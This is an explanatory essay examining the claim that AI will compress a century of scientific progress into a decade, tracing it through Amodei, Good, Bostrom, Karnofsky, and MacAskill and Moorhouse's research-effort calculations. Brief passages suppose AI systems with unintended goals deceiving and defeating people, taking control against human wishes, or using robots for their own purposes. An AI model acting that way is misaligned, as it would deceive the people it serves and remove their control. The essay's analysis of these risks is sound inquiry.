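# How AI-risk arguments use the claim that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade

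## What does "a century of progress in a decade" claim?

"A century of progress in a decade" is the prediction that advanced artificial intelligence will make science and technology advance about ten times faster than now, or more. People who make this prediction, called the acceleration claim, expect AI to take over the work of human researchers and do far more of it. The predicted result, decades of discoveries within a few years, is called scientific compression. Most versions of the claim start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do.

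Heads of AI companies make the claim when they describe the benefits their technology could bring, such as cures for most diseases and much longer lives. Many writers on the risks of AI make it too, and infer that decades' worth of dangers will also arrive within a few years.

### Amodei's compressed century

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how the world might look if AI goes well. His central prediction is that AI will let people make in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that human biologists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" and says it might include the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years. His ranges imply a speed-up of between fivefold and twentyfold, and he estimates that important discoveries will come at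 least ten times as fast.

The 5 to 10 years begin when what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, arrives. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work on a task alone for days or weeks, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

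The tenfold figure rests on a guess about where progress in biology comes from. Amodei, who trained in the field, thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of that progress, and that these discoveries are mostly new tools, such as better microscopes or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes a lack of talent limits how fast they come, because a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people more than once, and many could have been made years sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so enough AI biologists could pursue hundreds in parallel.

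Amodei also sets limits on the speedup. Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years, and these steps limit overall progress however fast the others go. He is "very skeptical" that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent if each round of experiments has a fixed minimum length but any number of experiments can run at the same time. A decade would then allow enough rounds, while a single year would not.

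He is less worried about clinical trials than one might expect. He attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months, and he assumes a delay of about a year for each new drug. He is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent things, and he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace.

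### Five claims in one phrase

People who talk about a century in a decade often run together five different claims:

1. AI capability grows fast.
2. AI speeds up research on AI itself.
3. AI speeds up science and technology in general.
4. Physical production grows explosively.
5. Society adopts the results quickly.

Only the claim about science and technology in general is the acceleration claim proper. An example shows how the five claims differ. Suppose that in one day an AI system reads everything on a disease and designs a molecule that would cure it.

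That large gain in capability may do little or nothing for AI research. A system can be excellent at chemistry but no help in building its successor, or it can help a little while a shortage of computer chips holds back the rest of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tentatively estimates how much capability gains raise the productivity of AI research. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In its model, AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The estimate from existing data is below that threshold, but the paper describes the uncertainty as vast and does not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

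*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason smarter models might not be enough. Greater capability raises the limit on what automated researchers could achieve, but it doesn't increase their number, and a fixed number of them cannot keep growth going. Greater efficiency adds researchers by letting the same chips run more copies. If both conditions hold and the loop closes, the result is an intelligence explosion, which is very fast growth in AI capability, usually because AI does the research that improves AI. This would lead to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Estimates of how long this would take vary enormously. In a 2014 scheme reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a passage from human-level AI to superintelligence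 "slow" if it took decades or centuries and "fast" if it took minutes to days.

Even with an intelligence explosion, faster drug design alone would not make drug development ten times faster. According to ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, development takes an average of about 31 months before human testing and about 95 months of clinical work after that. If AI cut the first 31 months to a day, the total would fall from 126 months to 95, making the process about a third faster. A later system that designed the drug in a minute instead of a day would make no noticeable difference to patients. For a tenfold gain, the whole process would have to take 12 or 13 months, close to the year that Amodei allows.

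*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) examined 405 drugs that the US regulator approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time from the first human study to approval was 8.3 years, and it stayed about the same throughout the decade. Amodei is right that some drugs go through much more quickly than others, and accelerated approval was associated with a saving of about three years. But even the fastest of the 405, a lung cancer treatment named osimertinib, took 984 days, more than two and a half times as long as the one year he assumes.

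A real drug, rentosertib, is now going through the same sequence. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI both to choose a target for a lung-scarring disease and to design the drug. The discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to naming a candidate drug. That stage usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, though another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, cautions that the 18-month figure comes from the industry itself. In September 2026 the company announced the first patient in the drug's phase III trial, the large final test before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial measures how much lung function patients lose over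 a year, and more intelligence can't shorten that year. If things go well, the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III, in 2029 or 2030.

Amodei could still be right, because thousands of drugs could in principle go through eight-year trials at the same time, if there were enough patients and hospitals. But a decade is too short for a second round of such trials, so researchers couldn't learn from the first batch and try again, and Amodei himself thinks that new treatments will need a few tries. For medicine, then, the tenfold figure depends at least as much on changing how people test drugs as on having brilliant AI to design them.

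Like trials, ordinary laboratory work can be slow. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty notes that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week. Biologists still cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a common bacterium without trying it. Simulating whole cells would replace many such experiments, but building the simulation first requires better data from real cells. McCarty shares Amodei's hope and thinks researchers should work on the slow steps now.

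Other fields have fewer of these obstacles, and some versions of the claim cover those fields too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a claim about average technological progress across all fields. They expect mathematics and computer science to advance faster than drug development, so their claim could come true even if medicine stood still and Amodei's claim failed. Their claim also doesn't depend on AI speeding up AI research, which the more cautious of their scenarios leaves out.

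Science could accelerate without any increase in physical production. If trials also sped up and regulators approved a hundred new cures a year, the supply of steel, housing and electricity might stay the same, because a cure is mostly information and a pill factory is small. An industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots replace most human labour, requires machines that can build more machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this would probably follow the acceleration of research. Amodei's essay describes much slower growth. Its highest figure comes from a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow by 20 percent a year, which would multiply their output about sixfold in a decade.

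Factories can also produce pills that nobody takes, because a health ministry doesn't license them, doctors distrust them, or patients refuse them. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he worries about people who opt out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the speed of capability gains and the speed of their spread through the economy as separate questions. AI companies could make very fast progress internally while the wider economy hardly changes, or modest AI improvements could spread so fast that they transform the economy. Evidence for one of the five claims is therefore at best weak evidence for the others.

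### A condition and a date

Each of these claims can also be made as a conditional or as a dated forecast. The conditional version is that if AI can stand in for human researchers, a century of progress will follow within a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse word their main thesis this way. A dated forecast drops the condition and adds a time. The short post that presented their paper to a wider public, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, says that people "should expect to see" the acceleration and that it may well begin before 2030.

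Amodei separates the question of when powerful AI will arrive from the question of how fast progress will be afterwards more carefully than many who quote him. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, said it might take much longer, and then put the question of timing aside to ask what would happen afterwards. In a later essay, he expected it perhaps within one to two years, as Fortune reported in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). If it arrived in 2027, his compressed century would end between 2032 and 2037. If it arrived in 2060, the progress he predicts in biology would come later, but the prediction would be no less true.

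The conditional claim can be much more likely than the forecast. Someone might be 90 percent confident that compression would follow once AI matched human researchers, and give such AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030. That implies an 18 percent chance that an acceleration starts this way before 2030. A critic who thinks AGI is decades away has so far objected only to the forecast. Pointing to eight-year drug trials is an objection to the conditional claim, and it would still apply if AGI arrived tomorrow.

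The claim also depends on what the AI is assumed to be able to do. Amodei asks his readers to imagine AI that can "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do", including experiments. The more abilities an author assumes, the more likely it is that such AI would speed up progress that much, but the AI may also take longer to arrive. Two people can therefore agree that "AGI" would bring a century of progress in a decade while imagining quite different systems.

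### The shared premise

Many writers on AI risk worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Many of them most fear AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Others fear new weapons, or a small group using AI to seize power. These writers have good reason to be suspicious of what AI companies say about their own products, so one might expect them to doubt that those products will do a century's research in ten years.

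Many people who warn about AI accept its promoters' claim that it will compress a century of progress into a decade. Forethought borrows Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses" to explain why the world should prepare for new bioweapons and automated armies. Amodei himself both promotes AI and warns about it. He runs a company that builds these systems, and he writes that the risks are all that stands between humanity and a very good future.

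## Did risk writers get the claim from the AI industry?

People who worried about superhuman machines had been making versions of the acceleration claim for decades before DeepMind, the oldest of the leading AGI companies, opened in 2010. OpenAI followed in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Risk writers therefore did not first get the claim from the companies' publicity, even though some readers first meet it in Amodei's essay. But risk writers and the companies later became so close that some of what the writers now believe does come from inside the industry.

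### From Good to Bostrom

Histories of the idea usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Good had been giving talks on the subject since 1962, according to a note in the paper reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument has a gap, although Gizmodo describes it as a simple and elegant proof. Each new machine might be harder to design than the last, and then the improvements would shrink until the explosion stopped.

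Good opens his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also calls it the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good was writing about machines that improve machines. In his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge extended the idea to technology in general. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century. Taken literally, that is a ten-thousandfold speed-up. He named human extinction as one possible result.

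Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, began as an enthusiast. In a 1996 essay he noted that computing speed doubled about every two years, and asked what would happen once computers did the research. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In 2000 he co-founded an institute to build such an AI, and he turned to the danger only later. By 2008 he was using the same kind of arithmetic to warn that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

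Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the worry to a wide audience. He estimated that a simulated brain running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Both calculations cover only thinking and leave out the time experiments take. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom needed an AI company's forecast to make them.

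### Karnofsky's "most important century"

The fullest account of the claim by a risk writer before Amodei's essay was Holden Karnofsky's *The "most important century" blog post series*, published between June and September 2021. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that also funds work on AI risk. He argues that this century could be the most important in human history, because AI could speed up science and technology so much that a very strange future arrives within decades.

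Karnofsky's argument depends on what he calls PASTA, or Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Several narrower systems could do this together, so he doesn't think AGI is necessary. He first illustrates how developers might train PASTA with a game in which an AI makes "moves", such as reading papers and designing experiments, and human judges score how much each move speeds up science. He expects PASTA to develop more gradually in practice, with some AIs learning to write papers, others to find errors in them and others to manage the work, until together they do everything researchers used to do.

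He thinks PASTA would cause an explosion because it would restore a feedback loop that drove most of economic history. More food once meant more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas produced more food. In his illustration, eight people live on eight units of food, and each has one idea that raises output by half. Together the ideas raise output to 205 units (8 × 1.5⁸), enough for 205 people, who then have 205 ideas. This loop stopped about two centuries ago, when people began to use extra resources to live better instead of having more children. AI could restart it, because extra resources would buy extra AI researchers. They could copy themselves, run at different speeds and look for cheaper ways to make more of themselves.

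In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky also argues that the growth we are used to can't last. He supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He took this calculation from *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. Hanson's version, which Vinding quotes in *The future of growth*, starts from faster growth and reaches the same limit.

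Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, explode or collapse, and that people should prepare for all three. The calculation doesn't show which will happen or when, and it is consistent with a slow stagnation that begins in the year 5000. He bases the case for an explosion on a longer stretch of history, in which growth has mostly accelerated. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to that history that reaches infinite growth this century, which Karnofsky interprets as growth as fast as physical limits allow.

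Such an explosion might produce what he calls digital people, who would be conscious but made of software that someone could copy, speed up or reset. They might live without disease or poverty, or under a ruler who controls the computers they run on. The second possibility leads to his premise about lock-in, that some society's rulers or values could become permanent. Dictators have never managed this, because they die, new generations replace old ones, and nobody can watch everyone. Digital rulers would not age and could use copies of themselves as police. They could program a virtual world to reset whenever something important changed, and he thinks such a society could stay the same for billions of years.

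Other dangers come from PASTA itself. Its designers might not know what goals it had picked up in training, and if those goals conflicted with human ones, it might deceive and defeat people. It could also invent devastating bioweapons or robot armies for itself or whoever controlled it.

In the roadmap to the *“Most Important Century” Series*, Karnofsky puts the chance of AI this powerful at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His last post, *Call to Vigilance*, urges readers to do whatever seems helpful on any view, such as research on making AI do what people intend, and to prepare to act when more is clear. He doesn't call for a particular campaign because he thinks many of the obvious actions could make things worse.

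He envisions a much larger speed-up than Amodei does. He suggests that developing PASTA a few months before anyone else could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. Amodei, who has a company to promote, doubts that anyone could get even one century of progress in a year. Since the higher estimate also came three years earlier, it is hard to believe that risk writers were repeating a sales pitch.

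### The weak points Karnofsky names

A month after finishing the series, Karnofsky described what he saw as its weakest point in *Weak point in “most important century”: full automation*. AI might be able to do 99 percent of what science needs but still be unable to run the experiments or get clearance from regulators, and that last 1 percent could hold back everything else. He adds that the experts whose forecasts he cites may have been imagining AI slightly less capable than PASTA, and that such AI could have a far smaller effect.

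How much the last 1 percent matters depends on how long it takes. If AI did most of a project instantly and the remaining steps took 1 percent of the original time, the project would finish a hundred times faster. If those steps took a tenth of the original time, it would finish ten times faster. The clinical stage of drug development takes far more than a tenth of the original time.

Karnofsky replies that a few fully automated activities might be enough. If AI could make ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, then energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively without the rest of the economy. None of these needs a clinical trial, so this growth wouldn't have to wait for the slowest steps in medicine. But it might not bring much of what people hope for from the claim, because a world could have plenty of robots and solar panels,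 and an AI that uses them for its own purposes, long before it had a cure for cancer.

He admits he hasn't shown convincingly that AI would avoid such bottlenecks. He expects further study to support him, partly because he has talked to many people and judged how well informed each of them is.

The second weak point is lock-in, and Karnofsky calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. Hanson had objected that societies would go on competing, and that an outside attack could disrupt even a perfectly controlled one. Karnofsky answers that the first developer of PASTA might become too powerful to attack, that the great powers might agree to divide up space, or that settlements in space might be easy to defend. *AGI and Lock-in*, a later and fuller treatment, argues that many features of society could stay fixed for millions or even trillions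 of years. Karnofsky thinks most of his case would hold without lock-in, because this would still be the last century in which humans could shape the handover to whatever comes after them.

### Are the claims too vague?

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, found Karnofsky's series too vague to argue with. The critic complained that Karnofsky never gives a test for how important a century is, so nobody can compare this one with any other. The headline claim is that this century "could" be the most important. Karnofsky gives a probability of 15 to 30 percent only later, and applies it to the claim "in one sense or another". He also writes that the general idea would still be right if the claim turned out to be false. To the critic, this looked like changing the claim to avoid refutation, and constantly calling the thesis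 "wild" looked like a way to disarm sceptics.

Another forum member replied that the critic had misquoted Karnofsky, who said that he examines strange ideas rigorously, not that a set of blog posts was rigorous. The critic thought the paraphrase was fair.

Karnofsky answered similar complaints from other readers. One objected to his term "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. By that standard, the reader said, existing software might already count, since the world economy grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020 but only about threefold during the eighty years of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky agreed that the term was vague but knew of no better one. The same reader pointed out that the definition of PASTA doesn't specify the size of the speed-up, so science could be automated so gradually that growth never looked unusual.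 Karnofsky replied that enough automation would bring faster progress than the world has ever seen, though he accepted that the series doesn't tightly prove this.

The criticism weakens the title more than the acceleration claim, which doesn't depend on how centuries rank against each other. However, the reader was right about PASTA. The series explains why more researchers would have more ideas, but gives no reason to expect science to go ten times as fast rather than twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse later tried to estimate how much faster science would go.

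Vinding points out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that most economists expect growth to keep slowing, which is also evidence against any explosion. When a forum reader raised these arguments, Karnofsky replied that, based on economic trends alone, he might put the chance of a growth explosion this century at 5 to 10 percent. The rest of his confidence comes from what he thinks AI will be able to do.

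### Caution and competition

In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky describes two frames, "caution" and "competition", for thinking about what to do if all of this is true.

In the caution frame, the worst outcomes come from haste. Developers in a hurry might build misaligned AI, or rival powers with very advanced technology might race to multiply and expand before anyone could stop them. Supporters of this frame want more trust between governments, less money for AI research, and enough time for humanity to decide what future it wants. In the competition frame, the outcome depends most on who develops advanced AI first, so its supporters want to speed up the countries or companies they trust. The same belief about how fast AI will change the world can therefore lead one person to try to slow AI development and another to join a company that builds AI.

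Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that most people will prefer competition for bad reasons. In his view, people enjoy helping the good guys win and are too sure who the good guys are, and speeding up AI is exciting and pays well. He thinks the choice depends heavily on how hard it is to prevent misalignment, which people disagree about widely. In an informal survey he cites, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that misalignment would badly damage the future below 5 percent, and others put it above 95 percent.

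In a later post, he described how a warning can backfire. Someone tries to explain that AI will be both powerful and dangerous, but the listener grasps only the first part and sets out to make sure the right people build it first.

### People, money and numbers

People worried about AI risk seem to have helped some of the AI companies get started. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed giving a fierce critic the credit, so his account needs some caution. The funding is easier to trace. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped found a Cambridge research centre on extinction risks, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. The centre's founding announcement, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain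 future*, starts from Good's paper.

Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, also funded AI development by giving OpenAI $30 million, and he took a seat on the company's board. He discussed the grant in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the foundation's grants, later invested in Anthropic. So the person who funds much of the writing on AI risk has also had a financial stake in an AI company, which readers should know about even though it doesn't make the writing wrong.

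The personal ties are just as close. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, and thanks her in *The "most important century" blog post series*. He joined Anthropic in 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before they published widely read forecasts of very fast AI progress. Working there may have made them more confident, but Kokotajlo, at least, already expected fast progress when he published a year-by-year forecast of AI in 2021, before he joined the company.

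The best evidence that risk writers borrowed from the industry is in the acknowledgements to Karnofsky's series. He claims almost no originality, and writes that a huge amount of his thinking came from Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei and Christiano had both recently worked at OpenAI. This matters because Karnofsky's answer to the problem of bottlenecks depends partly on whom he trusts. He doesn't name them, but if Amodei was one of them, an industry researcher helped persuade a leading risk writer of the step he finds hardest to prove. But Karnofsky also names Bostrom and Yudkowsky as influences, and understands that earlier futurists had shaped the circle he learned from.

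Risk writers also depend on the companies for data, because outsiders can't measure everything that happens inside an AI lab. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after a model's main training produce a threefold gain each year, which would compound to a 243-fold gain over five years. Readers can't easily check this estimate, and Anthropic benefits if people think its technology is improving quickly. Without the estimate, MacAskill and Moorhouse would still project growth, but slower growth, because they also count increases in computing power and better training methods.

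Risk writers borrowed some of their numbers from AI companies, along with phrases such as "country of geniuses". Both groups got the idea that AI would speed up all of science from Good and the writers who followed him. People worried about AI also gave the companies early money and encouragement. Amodei's essay and Karnofsky's series aren't independent judgements that the claim is true, because Karnofsky had learned much of what he thought from Amodei.

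## How do MacAskill and Moorhouse derive a century in a decade?

Karnofsky explained why automated researchers would speed up science, but he gave no reason to expect a tenfold speed-up in particular. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse try to calculate the size of the speed-up. They estimate how fast the research done by AI is growing and how much research a century of progress would take, then compare the two.

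Both estimates use what MacAskill and Moorhouse call research effort, the total cognitive work that goes into research, counted in human-researcher equivalents. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. They think this is fairly likely within a decade or two. The compressed century would happen in the ten years starting soon after parity, perhaps after a lag of a few years, which is not necessarily the decade from 2025.

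### How fast AI research effort is growing

AI developers have increased the computing power used in notable training runs about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Each year, better algorithms also cut the computing power needed to reach the same performance to about a third. Together these give a 13.5-fold annual increase in what MacAskill and Moorhouse call effective training compute, which they put at "over 10x" a year. The inputs are uncertain. For 2022 to 2024, the 90 percent interval for growth in the computing power of training runs is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, because most figures for the largest recent runs are informal estimates.

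MacAskill and Moorhouse next argue that better training methods make it possible to run more AI researchers. A developer with better methods can build a smaller model that performs as well as last year's larger one, and can run more copies of it on the same chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, which are short pieces of text. Less than three years later, a model with better test scores cost about $0.04 for the same amount. Inference compute, the computing power available for running models, also grows about 2.5-fold a year. If copies are ten times cheaper to run and there is 2.5 times as much computing power, developers can run 25 times as many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a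 year.

That figure leaves out improvements made after main training, which Anthropic estimates give a threefold gain and which would raise the figure to 75. It also leaves out the benefit of making AI researchers smarter rather than more numerous.

The estimate of a tenfold fall in running costs may be too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with a rule that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model. But a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a less favourable rule for language models, under which halving the running cost takes four times the training compute. Tenfold growth in training compute would then cut running costs only about 3.2-fold, and AI research effort would grow about 8-fold a year. The price data fit the tenfold figure better, although prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers compete harder.

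Human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year. A 25-fold annual increase is growth of 2,400 percent, so MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster. This makes little difference while AI does little research. A year before AI effort equals human effort, AI would add only about 4 percent to what humans were doing. A year after that point, the combined total would be 13 times what it was when the two were equal.

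### From research effort to technology

Adding researchers doesn't speed up progress in proportion. People tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for later, and researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Economists call these effects "fishing out" and "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation that includes both, known as an idea production function:

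growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, S is total research effort, and α is a constant that fits the equation to present conditions. The exponent λ represents overlap between researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so doubling research effort makes technology grow about 68 percent faster. The exponent β, which they set at 2.4, represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. At that value, once the level of technology has doubled, the same research effort produces less than a fifth of the growth it used to. Both values come from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while progress continued at roughly the same rate.

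If research effort grows 4 percent a year, technological growth in the equation settles at 1.25 percent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4). Technology here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In the calculation, "a century of progress" means only that productivity multiplies by about three and a half, as it would after 100 years of growth at 1.25 percent.

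To fit a century of progress into ten years, technology has to grow by 12.5 percent a year. Because research efforts overlap, effort would have to jump 21.5-fold to reach that speed at once. Ideas would then get harder to find ten times as fast as before, so effort would have to keep growing by 40 percent a year to maintain the speed, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say a century in a decade needs at least 600 times more research effort. In reality, effort would grow gradually, and they calculate that at a steady rate it would have to roughly double every year. Ten doublings come to 1,024, close to the figure of 1,000 that they use later.

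### The conservative and aggressive scenarios

The authors then estimate how much research effort AI would supply in the decade after parity. They give two scenarios, with yearly growth first and the ten-year total in brackets:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No growth | 2x (1,000x) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x (10,000x) | 5x (10 million x) |
| Inference compute | 2x (1,000x) | 2.5x (10,000x) |
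| AI research effort | 5x (10 million x) | 25x (100 trillion x) |

In the conservative scenario, a power shortage has stopped training runs from growing, and AI doesn't set off self-sustaining improvement in its own software. AI research effort still grows by a factor of ten million. When MacAskill and Moorhouse put this growth into their equation, technology ends the decade about 50 times more advanced than it began, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the normal rate.

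So far, the calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the requirement by ten, from 1,000 to 10,000. A footnote gives some support for this factor. It gives thinking a weight of 70 percent, because pay makes up about 70 percent of research spending, and gives physical work and equipment the other 30. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking must be 3.7 times larger and its later growth 43 percent faster to compensate. Together, these changes raise the 620 to between 7,000 and 10,000.

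MacAskill and Moorhouse appear to make a slip in their closing comparison. They set the 10,000-fold requirement against a "ten billion-fold increase" in a world where compute scaling halts and algorithms improve somewhat more slowly. This is their conservative scenario, for which their table gives 10 million. The table must be right, because 10,000 times 1,000 is 10 million. With the corrected figure, the conservative scenario supplies a thousand times as much research effort as they think a century of progress requires, rather than a million times as much.

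A thousandfold margin is smaller than it sounds because growth compounds. AI research effort must grow 2.5-fold a year to reach 10,000-fold in ten years, and the conservative scenario assumes fivefold. If algorithms stopped improving at parity, research effort would grow only as fast as inference compute, doubling each year and reaching about 1,000-fold. That would be roughly enough for a century of progress if research involved only thinking, but too little once experiments are allowed for.

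The growth in inference compute is also open to question. In the conservative scenario, inference compute doubles every year for a decade even though a power shortage is holding back training. The chips that run models need power too, but this growth could still happen if the shortage limits single enormous sites more than the electricity supply as a whole.

### Can the growth rates be trusted?

A cognitive scientist objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the paper measures human and AI research effort differently. In the paper, AI effort rises with computing power and better software, but human effort rises only with the number of researchers, even though people also get better computers every year.

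This is a fair objection to the claim that AI effort grows 600 times faster, but accounting for it wouldn't change much. If better tools made every human researcher 50 percent more productive each year, AI effort would still grow about 43 times faster. The century-in-a-decade calculation also doesn't use this ratio. It depends on how much total effort grows after parity.

It matters more whether 25 times as many copies would do 25 times as much research. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume so, but accept that there is room for disagreement. A million copies of one model might have the same ideas and so duplicate more work than a million people would. But they also cite economists who think that about half of the apparent overlap among human researchers is really a fall in average ability, because the most able people tend to become researchers first. Adding copies of an AI wouldn't lower average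 ability, so if the economists are right, the paper's estimate of progress would be too low.

The critic also doubted that the growth would last. Multiplying the rates is risky because they depend on each other. If algorithms improved more slowly, investors would have less reason to pay for chips, and both rates could fall together. Many technologies improve quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did when its cost began to fall more slowly. One of the paper's two authors replied that nobody should blithely assume the trends will continue. But the trends had already held while computing power grew by many powers of ten, so the author thought it reasonable to spread one's guesses about where they will end over many more.

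The software feedback loop in the aggressive scenario is also disputed. In this loop, AI improves AI software, and the improved AI then improves the software further, without needing more chips. The loop keeps going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that this has generally happened, and they put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50%.

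The critic pointed out that these estimates cover only four fields: computer vision, how efficiently AI learns by trial and error, and two types of program that solve particular kinds of mathematical problem. The data on the two machine-learning fields span only ten and four years, and the researchers who made the estimates warned of serious flaws in all of them. The author replied that returns needn't fall faster in broad fields than in narrow ones. Someone improving a checkers program, for instance, might run out of ideas sooner than someone improving a general system. Still, the author put the chance of such an explosion at perhaps 40 percent.

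If the critic is right about the loop, the aggressive scenario loses most of its support. The conservative scenario doesn't use the loop, although it assumes that algorithms get 2.5 times as efficient every year for ten years. AI might sustain that pace, since by then it would be doing at least as much research as all human researchers do.

### Experiments and equipment

Experiments are a more serious difficulty. Some can't begin until others have finished, and all need equipment and someone or something to carry them out. The author who replied on the forum gave an example in which AI makes the tasks that take up 20 percent of a researcher's time a thousand times faster. The researcher still gets at most 25 percent more done.

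MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would make each experiment more useful, because it could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work deciding which experiments to run and studying the results. It could also get more out of old data and, in fields such as materials science and robotics, often replace physical tests with simulations. They also expect strong incentives to build more laboratories. People could move into running experiments under the direction of AI scientists until robots could take over.

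All of this would help, but the paper does not measure how much. The equation with the 70 percent weight assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Taken literally, it implies that enough AI researchers could achieve any amount of progress with today's laboratories.

In another footnote, credited to a suggestion from Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less generous assumption. AI researchers do the work that can run in parallel first, and eventually extra researchers can do almost nothing useful except wait for experiments. Each tenfold increase in research effort then adds about 2.6 percentage points to the yearly growth of technology, so a ten million-fold increase raises growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent. The conservative scenario still meets the 15 percent target, but they admit that the case "no longer seems clear". They also leave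 out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which would lower the result.

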